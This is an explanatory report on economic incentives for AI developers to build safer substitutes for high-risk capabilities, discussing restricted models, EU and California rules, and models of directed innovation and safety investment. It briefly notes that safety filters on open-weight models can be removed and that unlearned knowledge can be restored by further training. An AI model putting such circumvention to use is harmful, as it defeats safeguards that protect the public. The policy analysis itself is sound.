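# Incentives for AI developers to build safer substitutes for high-risk capabilities under neutral regulation

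## What counts as a safer substitute and as a neutral rule

Some AI models can find weaknesses in software, which helps both the engineers who fix programs and the criminals who break into them. A developer can sell such a model in a version that answers every request about computer security, or in a restricted version that explains known flaws, reviews code and helps write patches, but refuses to write a working attack on a system unless the user has shown a right to test it. The restricted version would give most customers most of what they need and would be much less useful to criminals. A *high-risk capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause serious harm through misuse or malfunction, such as writing these attacks or designing dangerous biological agents. The restricted version is a *safer substitute*, meaning a product that serves most of the same buyers as a hazardous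 one with lower expected harm.

If the law neither subsidises nor penalises safer substitutes, the pressure on developers to invest in them has to come from buyers, reputation, liability and the price of insurance. That pressure may not be enough, because the restricted version costs money to build, it irritates some paying customers, and most of the people it protects are not customers.

### Three ways to build a safer AI product

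The quickest way to make a safer substitute is to leave the model's capabilities intact and restrict access to them. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, or vets customers before unlocking sensitive functions. Users may then face refusals of honest requests, paperwork, delays, and a supplier monitoring their confidential work. An ordinary programmer may hardly notice. Professionals who test other people's networks will notice every day, because their work looks much like a real attack. They are also the customers who would have paid most for the unrestricted model.

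Controls of this kind work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. Users can easily remove them from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, give the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter can be disabled by deleting one line of code. Users who resent a safeguard can also undermine it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the code locks that began to protect nuclear weapons from misuse in the 1960s. Military resentment delayed their introduction for years after they became compulsory, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

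A developer can instead keep hazardous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training material, or try to erase it after training. This approach is attractive for open-weight release because anyone who downloads or steals the model has less to unlock. But it also removes related knowledge that has legitimate uses. Moulange and colleagues observe that the same predictive accuracy speeds up work on vaccines and on pathogens, so the model may lack what a vaccine researcher needs. Vetting customers doesn't restore the missing knowledge, so a trusted customer who needs it must use a different model. The method suits biology better than cybersecurity, where fixing a flaw mostly requires knowing how to find it. A determined user can also weaken the protection by supplying the missing documents or training the model further.

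The remaining approach is to build a narrower system for the same job, such as a scanner that reports known types of flaw, or an assistant that answers questions but is not *agentic*, meaning that it cannot carry out a long series of actions on a network by itself. Users then need several tools instead of one, and they perform by hand the steps that an agent would have taken for them. However, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system with one task has a clear target and a bounded range of inputs, so different evaluators can measure its performance and repeat each other's results, whereas a general model has no such target. A buyer therefore has a better chance of checking the seller's claims about a narrow system, including those about safety.

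A narrow tool, however, is a safer substitute only if it lacks the hazardous capability. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins and other agents, are narrower than chatbots, but Moulange and colleagues worry that these tools could increase the maximum possible harm by enabling pathogens more transmissible or virulent than any known. They also cite an experiment in which a program that generated chemical structures, coupled with a toxicity predictor, rediscovered known nerve agents and proposed new compounds with similar predicted toxicity.

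Sandberg defines substitute technologies similarly, as means to the same ends with less risk, and gives clean energy and the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals as examples. He distinguishes them from "safety technologies", which modify the risky thing itself, and would probably count a filter around a model as one of these. But the filtered model is still a rival product to a buyer choosing between two offers, so the commercial question is the same. The broader idea of speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology is called *differential technology development*, and Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first articulating it. Sandberg writes that competition and a shared sense of importance can motivate developers, but that the record of green technology suggests they are rarely strong enough alone.

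### External harm and the alignment tax

Most of what makes a capability high-risk is what economists call *external harm*, which falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. For example, if a model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer. Bad advice, by contrast, harms the model's own user, who then has a reason to pay for a better one.

The other half of the problem is the *alignment tax*, the usefulness, speed or money lost by making an AI system safer. Some of it is lost sales, and some is staff and computing power that could have gone into the next product. For example, OpenAI publicly committed to give its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but, according to Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), later left the team with 1 to 2 percent. The tax can also be zero or negative. A model that follows instructions more reliably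 may be both safer and easier to sell, in which case developers already have an incentive to build it.

As an invented example, suppose that each customer of the unrestricted cybersecurity model creates $100 of value a year for the buyer and seller combined, after running costs, and that each customer of the restricted version creates $90. The $10 difference is the alignment tax. Suppose also that the unrestricted model does an average of $30 of damage to outsiders per customer, and the restricted one $5. After subtracting that damage, the unrestricted model is worth $70 per customer and the restricted one $85, so switching to the restricted model would be a net gain of $15. But because the damage falls on outsiders, the buyer and seller are still $10 better off with the unrestricted model.

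Society gains from the switch whenever the alignment tax, *t*, is less than *H* − *h*, where *H* is the external harm of the hazardous product and *h* is that of the substitute. Buyer and seller gain only when *t* < 0, unless reputation, liability or insurance makes them bear part of *H* − *h*. How large a part they bear in practice is an empirical question.

### Uniform rules and outcome-based rules

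*Neutral regulation* neither subsidizes the safer substitute nor burdens it more than the hazardous product. Two quite different rules fit that description, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

A *uniform rule* imposes the same duties on both products, whatever their risk, such as requiring an outside audit of every model. An *outcome-based rule* applies the same test to both products but charges each for the harm it does. In the example above, a charge equal to external harm would leave the unrestricted model with $70 and the restricted one with $85, so the developer would now prefer the restricted one without any special treatment for it. Strict liability, the duty to pay for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless, only approximates such a charge. Somebody has to trace the harm to the product and put a figure on it, which is hard when a criminal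 used the model as one tool among several, and the worst outcomes could cost more than the company owns.

A uniform rule does nothing to close the gap between $100 and $90, and it can widen it. Suppose the yearly audit costs $1 million for any product. That is $1 per customer for an established model with a million customers, but $50 per customer for a new substitute with 20,000, so the comparison becomes $99 against $40. The same legal duty costs the substitute fifty times as much per customer. Fixed costs are a real problem for small developers in biology. Moulange and colleagues estimated in 2023 that RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source program that predicts protein shapes, would cost about $10,000 to train, and noted that many makers of such tools lack the money and expertise for serious cybersecurity. An outside audit could easily cost more than training the model.

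Delay can also put a substitute at a disadvantage. If a new model must pass a review before sale while existing models stay on the market, the review protects the existing models from competition, even if no one intends it to, and a longer review protects them more. Legislators often start with new products because withdrawing old ones is disruptive, and a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes enforcement of Europe's AI rules as having begun with new models. The delay matters because early products tend to become entrenched. According to Sandberg, the first technology in a field attracts investment, sets standards, builds up a network of users and influences the rules that later arrivals must meet.

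Rules that single out a newcomer by name are not neutral, because they place an extra burden on a substitute. Sandberg's example is margarine, which North American governments taxed and regulated heavily, and which Canada banned from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for protection. The audit and the review, by contrast, meet the definition of neutrality on paper, and their bias is visible only in their costs.

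### Where three current AI rules stand

The European Union's AI Act contains a nearly pure uniform rule for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The current text of *Article 51*, on the AI Act Service Desk, classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. Developers of models in this class have extra duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

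The two versions in the cybersecurity pair come from essentially the same training run, so they fall on the same side of the compute threshold, and the developer gets no regulatory relief for restricting one of them. Filtering biology papers out of the training data barely changes the total compute. Only the narrow system is likely to fall below the threshold, and it would do so because it is small or specialised, whether or not it is safe. Moulange and colleagues estimate that RoseTTAFold needed at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about 1/27,000 of the European threshold. They report that even the most advanced biological design tools need far less computation than large language models.

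The threshold misses some strong general models as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a vetoed 2024 California bill that set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. They argue that the bill would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's small model o1-mini, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also expect companies to try to keep models just below any such threshold. This gives developers an incentive to use less training computation, which is different from removing a hazard. They propose that a developer's yearly spending on research or computing should trigger regulation instead. This would spare a small newcomer the fixed costs, but it would not by itself give a large company a reason to prefer one of its own products over another.

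European legislators knew that computation was a proxy for capability. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding benchmarks of capability. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a company may also contest the presumption for an individual model by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. This may not help safer substitutes much, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that keeps its dangerous skills behind a filter still has them, and even a leading model stripped of virology would probably still match the most advanced models on nearly everything else.

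The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they meet the Act's duties, takes comparative safety into account. Measure 10.2 in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) normally requires signatories to publish summaries of their risk reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but exempts "similarly safe or safer models". A second, more valuable exemption is from the duty to bring in independent outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code in *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this duty does not apply if a model has already been proven comparably safe or if reasonable efforts fail to find an evaluator. Safer models are still subject to Measure 10.1, which covers the records that a company must keep ready for the EU's AI Office.

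The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that the safety comparison depends on similar benchmark performance and similar characteristics such as architecture, and that a company typically has this information only about its own models. The FAR.AI talk illustrates the clause with a developer that trains three sizes of model together, demonstrates the safety of the largest and applies similar protections to a smaller one. The exemption therefore suits a smaller version of an approved model. A start-up whose product is safer because it works on different principles has no similar approved model to compare it with, and on this reading it would face the whole assessment. The clause relaxes a uniform rule for lower-risk models, but it also favours companies that already have an approved model.

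The code's glossary also affects the cybersecurity pair. When models are compared under the code, each version counts separately, even if versions differ only in their safeguards, so the restricted version can at least be compared as a model of its own. For risk assessment generally, however, "model" includes the most advanced versions and their variants with few or no safeguards, so a developer cannot narrow the assessment by pointing only to the restricted version.

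One part of the code, incident reporting, does depend on outcomes. A signatory whose model played a part in a serious incident must report to the authorities within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The same test applies to every model, and products that do more damage trigger reports more often. But reporting brings only paperwork and exposure, a burden far smaller than the harm.

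California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered a strong reward for verified safety, but amendments left only a weak one. Under the May 2025 version, private bodies would have certified AI models. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the reward for certification as a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care: in a lawsuit over harm, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Later amendments removed this presumption, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Another draft called for a "minimum compliance standard" and a higher "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* analysis. The higher standard, which has also been dropped, might have given the maker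 of a safer substitute something to advertise.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", expert auditors of AI risk, by the start of 2028, and an executive order has since moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire such an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the standards identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

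The legal benefit to a verified developer is therefore a piece of evidence, not a presumption. That evidence has little to do with substitution, because the audits defined in the law examine the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A well-run seller of the unrestricted cybersecurity model could present such an audit as readily as the seller of the restricted version. The wording also doesn't specify which side an audit helps, so one that found faults the company then ignored might help the person suing. SB 813 is neutral in the uniform sense, though it is voluntary. The software trade association BSA objected that the bill could create an expectation that a state-designated auditor is necessary even where other checks would fit better. If buyers or courts come to expect the audit, the fixed-cost problem returns and will affect small developers first.

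Subsidy proposals are openly non-neutral. Arbel would give companies tax credits for safety research, give businesses a tax reduction (10 percent in his illustration) on what they spend on certified AI services, and put developers with a strong safety record ahead in federal procurement. California has taken a cautious first step of this kind in its own purchasing. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) reports that an order of March 2026 gave two state departments 120 days to recommend vendor certifications for state contracts.

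## Economic models of which technology gets developed

Suppose a developer already sells the unrestricted cybersecurity model and is deciding whether to build the restricted one and sell it instead. Let *V* be the profit from a product before any payment for harm, *L* the payments for harm that the developer expects to make, and *D* the cost of developing the substitute. With *h* for the hazardous product and *s* for the safer one, the developer makes the switch if

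(*V*ₛ − *V*ₕ) + (*L*ₕ − *L*ₛ) > *D*

The profit difference is normally negative because of the alignment tax. The liability difference is what the developer saves on damages, settlements and insurance.

In an invented example, an unrestricted model earns its developer $100 million over the product's life, and a restricted one earns $92 million. The developer expects to pay $8 million for harm from the unrestricted model and $1 million for harm from the restricted one, which would cost $5 million to develop. Switching to the restricted model would reduce earnings by $8 million and expected liability by $7 million. The developer would be $1 million worse off before development costs and $6 million worse off after them, so it does not build the restricted model.

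Suppose the unrestricted model does 60 of harm in total and the restricted one 10, mostly to outsiders. If the lost profit is the only value lost, society would gain 37 from a switch that costs the developer 6. If the law made the developer pay for half of all harm, its expected liability would be 30 for the unrestricted model and 5 for the restricted one, so it would build the substitute.

| Whose gain | Change in profit | Harm or liability avoided | Development cost | Net gain |
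|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, liabilities of 8 and 1 | −8 | +7 | −5 | −6 |
| Society, harms of 60 and 10 | −8 | +50 | −5 | +37 |
| Developer, liable for half the harm | −8 | +25 | −5 | +12 |

With these numbers, liability changes the developer's decision once it covers more than 26 percent of the harm. The developer responds only to the difference between the two products' liabilities. Doubling both liabilities, to 16 and 2, would make switching worth 1. Adding 20 to both would not change the value of switching, so a court or insurer that cannot tell the two products apart gives the developer no reason to switch, however much it charges.

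A compliance cost that is the same for both models doesn't affect which one the developer chooses. If an audit costs 10 per product, profit falls from 100 to 90 for the unrestricted model and from 92 to 82 for the restricted one, so the gap is still 8. This holds only if the developer withdraws the unrestricted model when it releases the restricted one, so that it pays for one audit either way.

Many developers would rather keep selling the unrestricted model to professionals and offer the restricted one alongside it. Suppose that adding the restricted model raises total profit by 12 before development and audit costs, after accounting for customers who switch from the old model and any change in liability. Development costs 5, which leaves a gain of 7, but a second audit costing 10 turns that into a loss of 3. A start-up that sells only the safer product also has to pay for an audit without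 saving the cost of an old one. If the audit rule exempts products already on the market, even a straight replacement looks worse, because the developer gives up a product that needs no audit for one that does, and its loss grows from 6 to 16.

### Why research goes to the technology already ahead

The profits from developing a technology depend on earlier research, and an early product's larger market attracts more research. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models this process for climate policy. In the model, an economy makes one final good from a clean input and a dirty input, such as renewable and fossil fuel energy. In each period, each scientist chooses which input's machines to work on. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns a one-period patent, and later scientists build on the improved machine.

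Apart from the odds of success, three effects multiply together to give the profit from clean research relative to dirty research:

- The price effect favours the technology that is behind, because its output is scarcer and sells for more.
- The market-size effect favours the sector with more workers, because they use more machines and an inventor has more to sell.
- The productivity effect favours the technology that is ahead, because a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10 percent improvement to a poor one.

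Which technology the product of these effects favours depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the market size and productivity effects together outweigh the price effect. If research on either technology is equally likely to succeed, the relative profit of clean research is then roughly the clean technology's relative productivity raised to the power (1 − α)(ε − 1), where α is the share of machines, as opposed to labour, in production.

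If α = ½ and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, clean research earns half as much as dirty research when ε is 3 (a power of 1) and about a quarter as much when ε is 5 (a power of 2). Scientists who want the larger profit improve the dirty technology, which widens the gap and makes clean research even less profitable by comparison in the next period. If the dirty technology starts far enough ahead, all research in the model goes to it indefinitely, and pollution eventually destroys the environment beyond recovery.

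A temporary subsidy can break this loop. In the example with ε at 3, the government would at first have to slightly more than double the profits of clean research. If each period of research improves a technology by 5 percent, the clean technology overtakes the dirty one after 15 periods. The market-size and productivity effects then favour clean research, and the government can end the subsidy. If the government had waited 15 periods to start, the dirty technology's lead would have grown to more than four to one. The subsidy would then have had to more than quadruple the profits of clean research at first and last about 30 periods.

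Neutral regulation rules out such a subsidy, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tax on the profits of dirty technology redirects research just as well. An outcome-based rule could therefore redirect research toward the safer substitute if it took a large enough share of the hazardous product's profits for long enough. In the example, that share starts at just over half.

Charging for harm does not make inventors consider how their work benefits later inventors. The best policy in the model therefore combines a tax on dirty production with a subsidy for clean research. A government that used only the tax would typically have to set it higher, which would reduce present consumption more than necessary. Similarly, even if AI developers were charged accurately for the harm their products do, they could still have too little incentive to work on safer ones.

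For a temporary push to be enough, the clean and dirty technologies must also be strong substitutes, which in this model means that ε is at least 1/(1 − α), or 2 in the example. With weaker substitutes, dirty production keeps growing even after all research has moved to clean technology, and only permanent intervention prevents disaster. If the dirty technology uses a resource that is running out, its rising cost eventually shifts research to the clean one without intervention. Hazardous AI capabilities have no obvious equivalent to such a resource.

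The paper also considers research that cuts the pollution from existing machines instead of replacing them. Subsidies can also redirect scientists to this kind of research, but they have to be permanent. A less polluting version of the old machine keeps the old technology in use, so working on its rival never becomes more profitable for scientists.

### When nobody knows which path is harmful

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) drops the climate model's assumption that everyone knows which technology is dirty. Its model, inspired by the debate over AI, has two research paths, A and B, and two periods. Half the industries are better suited to A and half to B. Each path has the same chance of being harmful, at most one half, and people discover any harm only through use. Scientists choose the path on which they expect to earn more, and those on the same path share its profits.

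At first the paths look identical, and the scientists split evenly between them. Suppose that A then advances by Δ and B does not. In the next period, another advance in A earns its inventors Δ/2 if B stands still and 5Δ/12 if B also advances. An advance in B earns Δ/4 if A stands still and Δ/6 if A advances. Even the lower return on A exceeds the higher return on B, because B can at most catch up, so more than half of the scientists choose A. The model lets scientists and customers change paths at no cost, so the leading path probably attracts them more strongly in practice.

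Some of this crowding is wasteful even when both paths are harmless. A scientist compares the average return on each path and ignores how little one more person adds to a crowded path's chance of success. Under Gans's assumptions, a path that should have more than half of the scientists attracts too many.

Using a technology also builds its safety record. If every industry adopts A and no harm appears, people in Gans's model can be certain that A is safe, while the unused B remains as suspect as before. If industries split evenly between A and B, and each began with a 40 percent chance of being harmful, a period without harm lowers both chances to 25 percent. A safer substitute without customers cannot build such a record. The certainty is unrealistic for AI, because a system capable of helping someone cause a rare catastrophe could be used for years without doing so.

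Nuclear power has a similar history. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer, according to research that Gans cites. But the submarine programme used light-water reactors, and private companies outside Canada later invested in the same design. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, add that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". That rule applied to every applicant and protected the design that was already ahead. Because a military programme created the lead, the case is better evidence of how a lead persists than of how a market produces one.

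Research on the leading path should sometimes continue even after that path is found to be harmful. Suppose that each advance adds 10 of value and that a harmful technology does 15 of damage. The leading path, A, is harmful, so it isn't worth using after one advance, but it is after two, when its value reaches 20. Path B has had no advances, and its harm is unknown. If the chance that B is harmful is above one third, society does better if most scientists keep working on A. The choice is easier for the restricted cybersecurity model, because there is already good reason to think it less dangerous than the unrestricted one.

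Gans then ranks four policies for a technology path that has proved harmful in use. A ban on research ranks last because companies keep using the existing version, which continues to cause harm. A ban on using the technology stops that harm and still moves scientists to the other path, since nobody can sell improvements to the banned one. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, and can do better because customers return if research makes the technology valuable enough to cover the tax.

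In Gans's comparison, liability never does worse than the tax. The tax falls only on the path with proven harm, and it drives scientists to the alternative as if it were safe. Under liability, users and inventors on both paths expect to pay for whatever harm occurs, so they also consider the chance that the newer technology is dangerous. Liability is an outcome-based rule in the sense used here, and this result is the strongest theoretical support for relying on one.

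The ranking depends on the size of the harm and on who can pay for it. Gans caps liability at the value that the technology creates. In the example, liability for an early version of B that creates 10 of value and does 15 of damage is at most 10, so it looks better to its users than it should. Liability is similarly limited for a start-up with an unproven AI product and little money. If a harmful path did more than 20 of damage, even two advances would not make it worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for bans would then be stronger. An AI model that helped someone start an epidemic would probably be such a case. Gans also assumes that courts can attribute the harm and collect from both the inventors and the users, which he calls optimistic.

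Bryan and Teodoridis, who apply this research to AI, would limit advance restrictions to specific harms that regulators can foresee and prevent. They also warn that strong liability can discourage useful experiments, because an innovator pays for the damage while others receive much of the benefit. In the switching condition, the developer of a safer model pays all of *D*, and competitors may copy what it learns.

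### One charge for many uses

A general AI model may be used in schools, banks and power stations, and it could do very different amounts of damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly different sectors should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, but a sector that has already adopted the technology may be unable to give it up if a disaster happens, so it can be better to wait.

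The model's numerical illustration assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, that half of the sectors using it could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because in this model a more capable technology also does more damage. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, most of which nobody has measured well.

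Companies move sooner than this because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator could correct the timing with a separate charge for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its companies don't bear. Setting such charges takes detailed knowledge of every sector, so Acemoglu and Lensman also examine a single charge for all of them.

A single charge cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Suppose a disaster would do 10 units of damage through tutoring software, of which the tutoring company bears 8, and 50 through social media, of which the platform bears 2. If the two sectors are otherwise alike, the platform has less to lose and adopts first at any common charge. A charge high enough to delay the platform delays the tutoring company even longer, although tutoring is much less dangerous. A single charge can produce the best result only if the companies in the sectors most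 dangerous to society would also bear the most damage themselves.

Where the two rankings differ, a "regulatory sandbox" may work better. In this paper, that means less dangerous sectors can use the technology freely while more dangerous ones must wait until a set date. If companies in every sector bear less than the full damage, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. Combining it with a single charge is generally better than using either alone. But the sandbox isn't a uniform rule, because it treats sectors differently according to their danger.

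This model is about adopting a technology, not developing a substitute for it, but the problem of order applies to both. A developer under a uniform rule will build safer versions first where its own exposure is greatest. It might redesign a chatbot whose users can sue before it restricts a capability that threatens strangers, even if the strangers face far more harm. An outcome-based rule avoids this only if someone measures the damage separately for each use, which is the information the regulator lacked.

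### How well the assumptions fit AI

None of these papers estimates ε for AI models, which is how readily buyers would substitute a restricted model for an unrestricted one. It surely varies between buyers. It is high for ordinary programmers but low for professional network testers, who would pay the most for the unrestricted model, and a temporary push won't make those testers switch.

High substitutability also helps only after the safer product has caught up. Until then it weakens the incentive to develop that product, because buyers who can easily switch will buy whichever product is better today. Raising ε from 3 to 5 in the example cut the relative profit of clean research from a half to about a quarter.

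Competition between sellers can also either help or hurt safety. Bryan and Teodoridis describe work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on the choice between selling a safer but slightly worse product and a more harmful but slightly better one. Intense competition makes the safer product harder for a conscientious company to sell, but the company also gives up less by trying, because profits are low either way. Other papers model the AI industry directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a company that provides an AI model can charge the firms that build on it more if the model is safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes when two competing developers would slow down without government intervention.

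Which product is ahead depends on how the developer makes the safer one. A restricted version of a leading model starts out almost as advanced as the original, and every general improvement benefits both. The climate model, by contrast, assumes that better fossil-fuel technology does nothing for renewable energy, although its main results still hold with some spillover. Because the restricted version shares so much with the original, it has little catching up to do, and the trap described by Acemoglu and colleagues hardly applies.

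Narrow tools and systems that cannot act on their own start at a large disadvantage. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how powerful hardware, larger models, growing demand and the surrounding software have reinforced one another in AI, a kind of path dependence that economists also look for in patent records. A company building on different principles cannot rely on much of that hardware, software and demand.

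The restricted version is cheap to build, but it resembles pollution controls on old machines, which needed permanent support in the climate model. A different kind of system might eventually attract research without outside pressure, but it starts so far behind that few companies would pay to develop it. A short period of strong pressure from courts or buyers would probably lead companies to build additional restricted versions but few new kinds of system.

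Safety work in AI often benefits the main product, contrary to the remaining assumption that it does not. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that companies competing to sell better coding assistants may make their models more controllable without aiming for safety. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition draws human and AI labour away from safety research and into capabilities.

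Shared benefits make safety research more profitable, but they don't necessarily make a developer sell the safer product. In the first example, liability is 8 for the unrestricted model and 1 for the restricted one, and the developer earns 92 from the unrestricted model after liability if it does no research. If the research costing 5 also adds 10 to the profit from either version, the developer would earn 97 from the unrestricted model and 96 from the restricted one, after liability and research costs. It would therefore pay for the research and keep selling the unrestricted model. It would switch if the restricted model earned more than 1 in additional profit unavailable to the unrestricted model, for instance from a hospital that refuses to buy the unrestricted version.

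## Game-theory models of safety investment by AI companies

A developer's best choice often depends on what other companies do. A company that spends less on safety may beat a more careful rival to market, and one that sells its model to other businesses may leave the safety work to them. Game theory studies such decisions, in which each party anticipates and responds to the others. Two recent game-theory models cover the AI supply chain, where an *upstream provider* makes a general AI model and *downstream firms* build products on it. Their results differ on whether a weak safety rule can make products less safe.

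### One provider and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, examines how much AI companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same provider's model for their chatbots. The chatbots cut costs but sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a fine.

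The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access. Next, the firms decide how much further safety training to pay for, and finally how much to produce. Each company maximises its own profit at every step, and the provider can work out in advance how the firms will react. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*n*^β

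Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training behind the firm's product, measured in units of data, *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and *b* is the accident penalty, which determines how much imperfect training adds to that cost. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as *n* grows. Tsoy takes this form from the "scaling laws" of machine learning, in which errors fall along a smooth curve as training increases.

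A firm adds safety data until the next unit costs as much as it saves. The total it aims for is

*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of one unit of data, and *A* is the profit the firm loses when its cost per unit of output rises by one. A firm with more sales has a larger *A*, so it aims for more safety.

Suppose that β = 1 and *bA*/λ = 400. The firm then aims for 20 units of data. If each unit costs 1, it spends 20 on data and expects to lose 20 to accidents, for a total of 40. The total would be 50 with 10 units and about 43 with 30. Doubling the accident penalty raises the firm's choice to about 28 units and reduces accidents by about 29 percent. Halving accidents would require quadrupling the penalty. A legal minimum below 20 units changes nothing because the firm already exceeds it, while a minimum of 30 would raise its total cost by about 3.

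The provider's training counts towards the total. If it is worth 8 units to each firm, each firm adds 12 to reach 20. If an auditor makes the provider raise its contribution to 14, each firm adds only 6 and the product is no safer. Auditing the provider therefore improves safety only if the auditor requires more than the 20 units the firms would have reached anyway.

Competition generally pushes firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so its gain comes mostly at their expense. Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1) and each chooses 20 units of safety investment. If they coordinated to maximise joint profit, each would choose only about 13. But each firm may invest less when it has more competitors. With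 two firms instead of five, each would sell more and choose about 24 units.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because it has to bargain for a share of the benefit after paying for training that helps every firm. Suppose there are 20 firms, the provider captures half of what its training saves them, and its data is less relevant to their tasks, so that x units of it are worth only √x units of a firm's own. The provider then collects 25 units, worth 5 to each firm. The industry would do better with 100 units, worth 10 to each, because the extra 75 would save the firms 100 units of their own. In this example the firms make up the shortfall with their own training, so the provider's underinvestment wastes money without reducing safety. With enough firms, however, the provider's training alone exceeds the level they would choose, and any cut in it makes the products less safe.

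If a regulator moved part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider would charge higher fees and safety investment would stay the same. Adding new liability encourages safety work by making each accident more expensive, but it also discourages that work by reducing profits and sales. The first effect is stronger when safety training can avoid most of the added cost.

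These results apply to a limited kind of harm. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and studies small errors that recur often enough to follow a smooth curve. The costs of those errors fall on the firms that use the model. External harm enters *b* only to the extent that fines or lost reputation pass it on. If the firm in the example pays for a quarter of the harm it causes, paying for all of it would raise its choice from 20 units to 40. More safety investment than would maximize the industry's profit can therefore still be far too little for everyone else.

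### How a weak minimum can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a legal minimum for safety can make a technology less safe. In its simplest model, a regulator announces its rules, and then one provider and one firm agree how to divide the revenue. The provider brings the technology to some level of safety, and the firm can then raise it further. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, and buyers pay in proportion to the final level of safety.

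Suppose a product with a safety level of 1 would bring in $100 million, the companies share revenue equally, and raising safety by 1 would cost either company $100 million. Without regulation, the provider raises safety from 0 to 0.25 for $6.25 million, and the firm raises it from 0.25 to 0.50 for the same amount. The product brings in $50 million, so each company makes a profit of $18.75 million.

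Now suppose the law requires the firm, but not the provider, to reach 0.40, a level the product already exceeds. The provider can now spend nothing on safety and still expect the firm to reach 0.40. Revenue falls to $40 million, but the provider gets $20 million of it, which is more than its old profit of $18.75 million. The firm spends $16 million to comply and keeps $4 million, which is better than leaving the market, so the final product is less safe than it was without the law.

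The legal minimum protects the provider from the consequences of doing nothing. In an unregulated market, if the provider had done nothing, the firm would have stopped at 0.25 and the provider would have earned only $12.5 million.

The same calculation for other minimums gives the following results:

| Legal minimum | Level reached by provider | Final safety | Provider's profit ($ million) | Firm's profit ($ million) |
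|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 0.40 for the firm | 0 | 0.40 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.60 for the firm | 0.05 | 0.60 | 29.7 | 0 |
| 0.40 for the provider | 0.40 | 0.65 | 16.5 | 26.25 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25 | 25 |

A stricter minimum for the firm does raise safety, but the provider contributes just enough to keep the firm in business and takes all the profit. A minimum of 0.40, which backfired when applied to the firm, raises safety to 0.65 when applied to the provider, because the firm still adds its usual 0.25.

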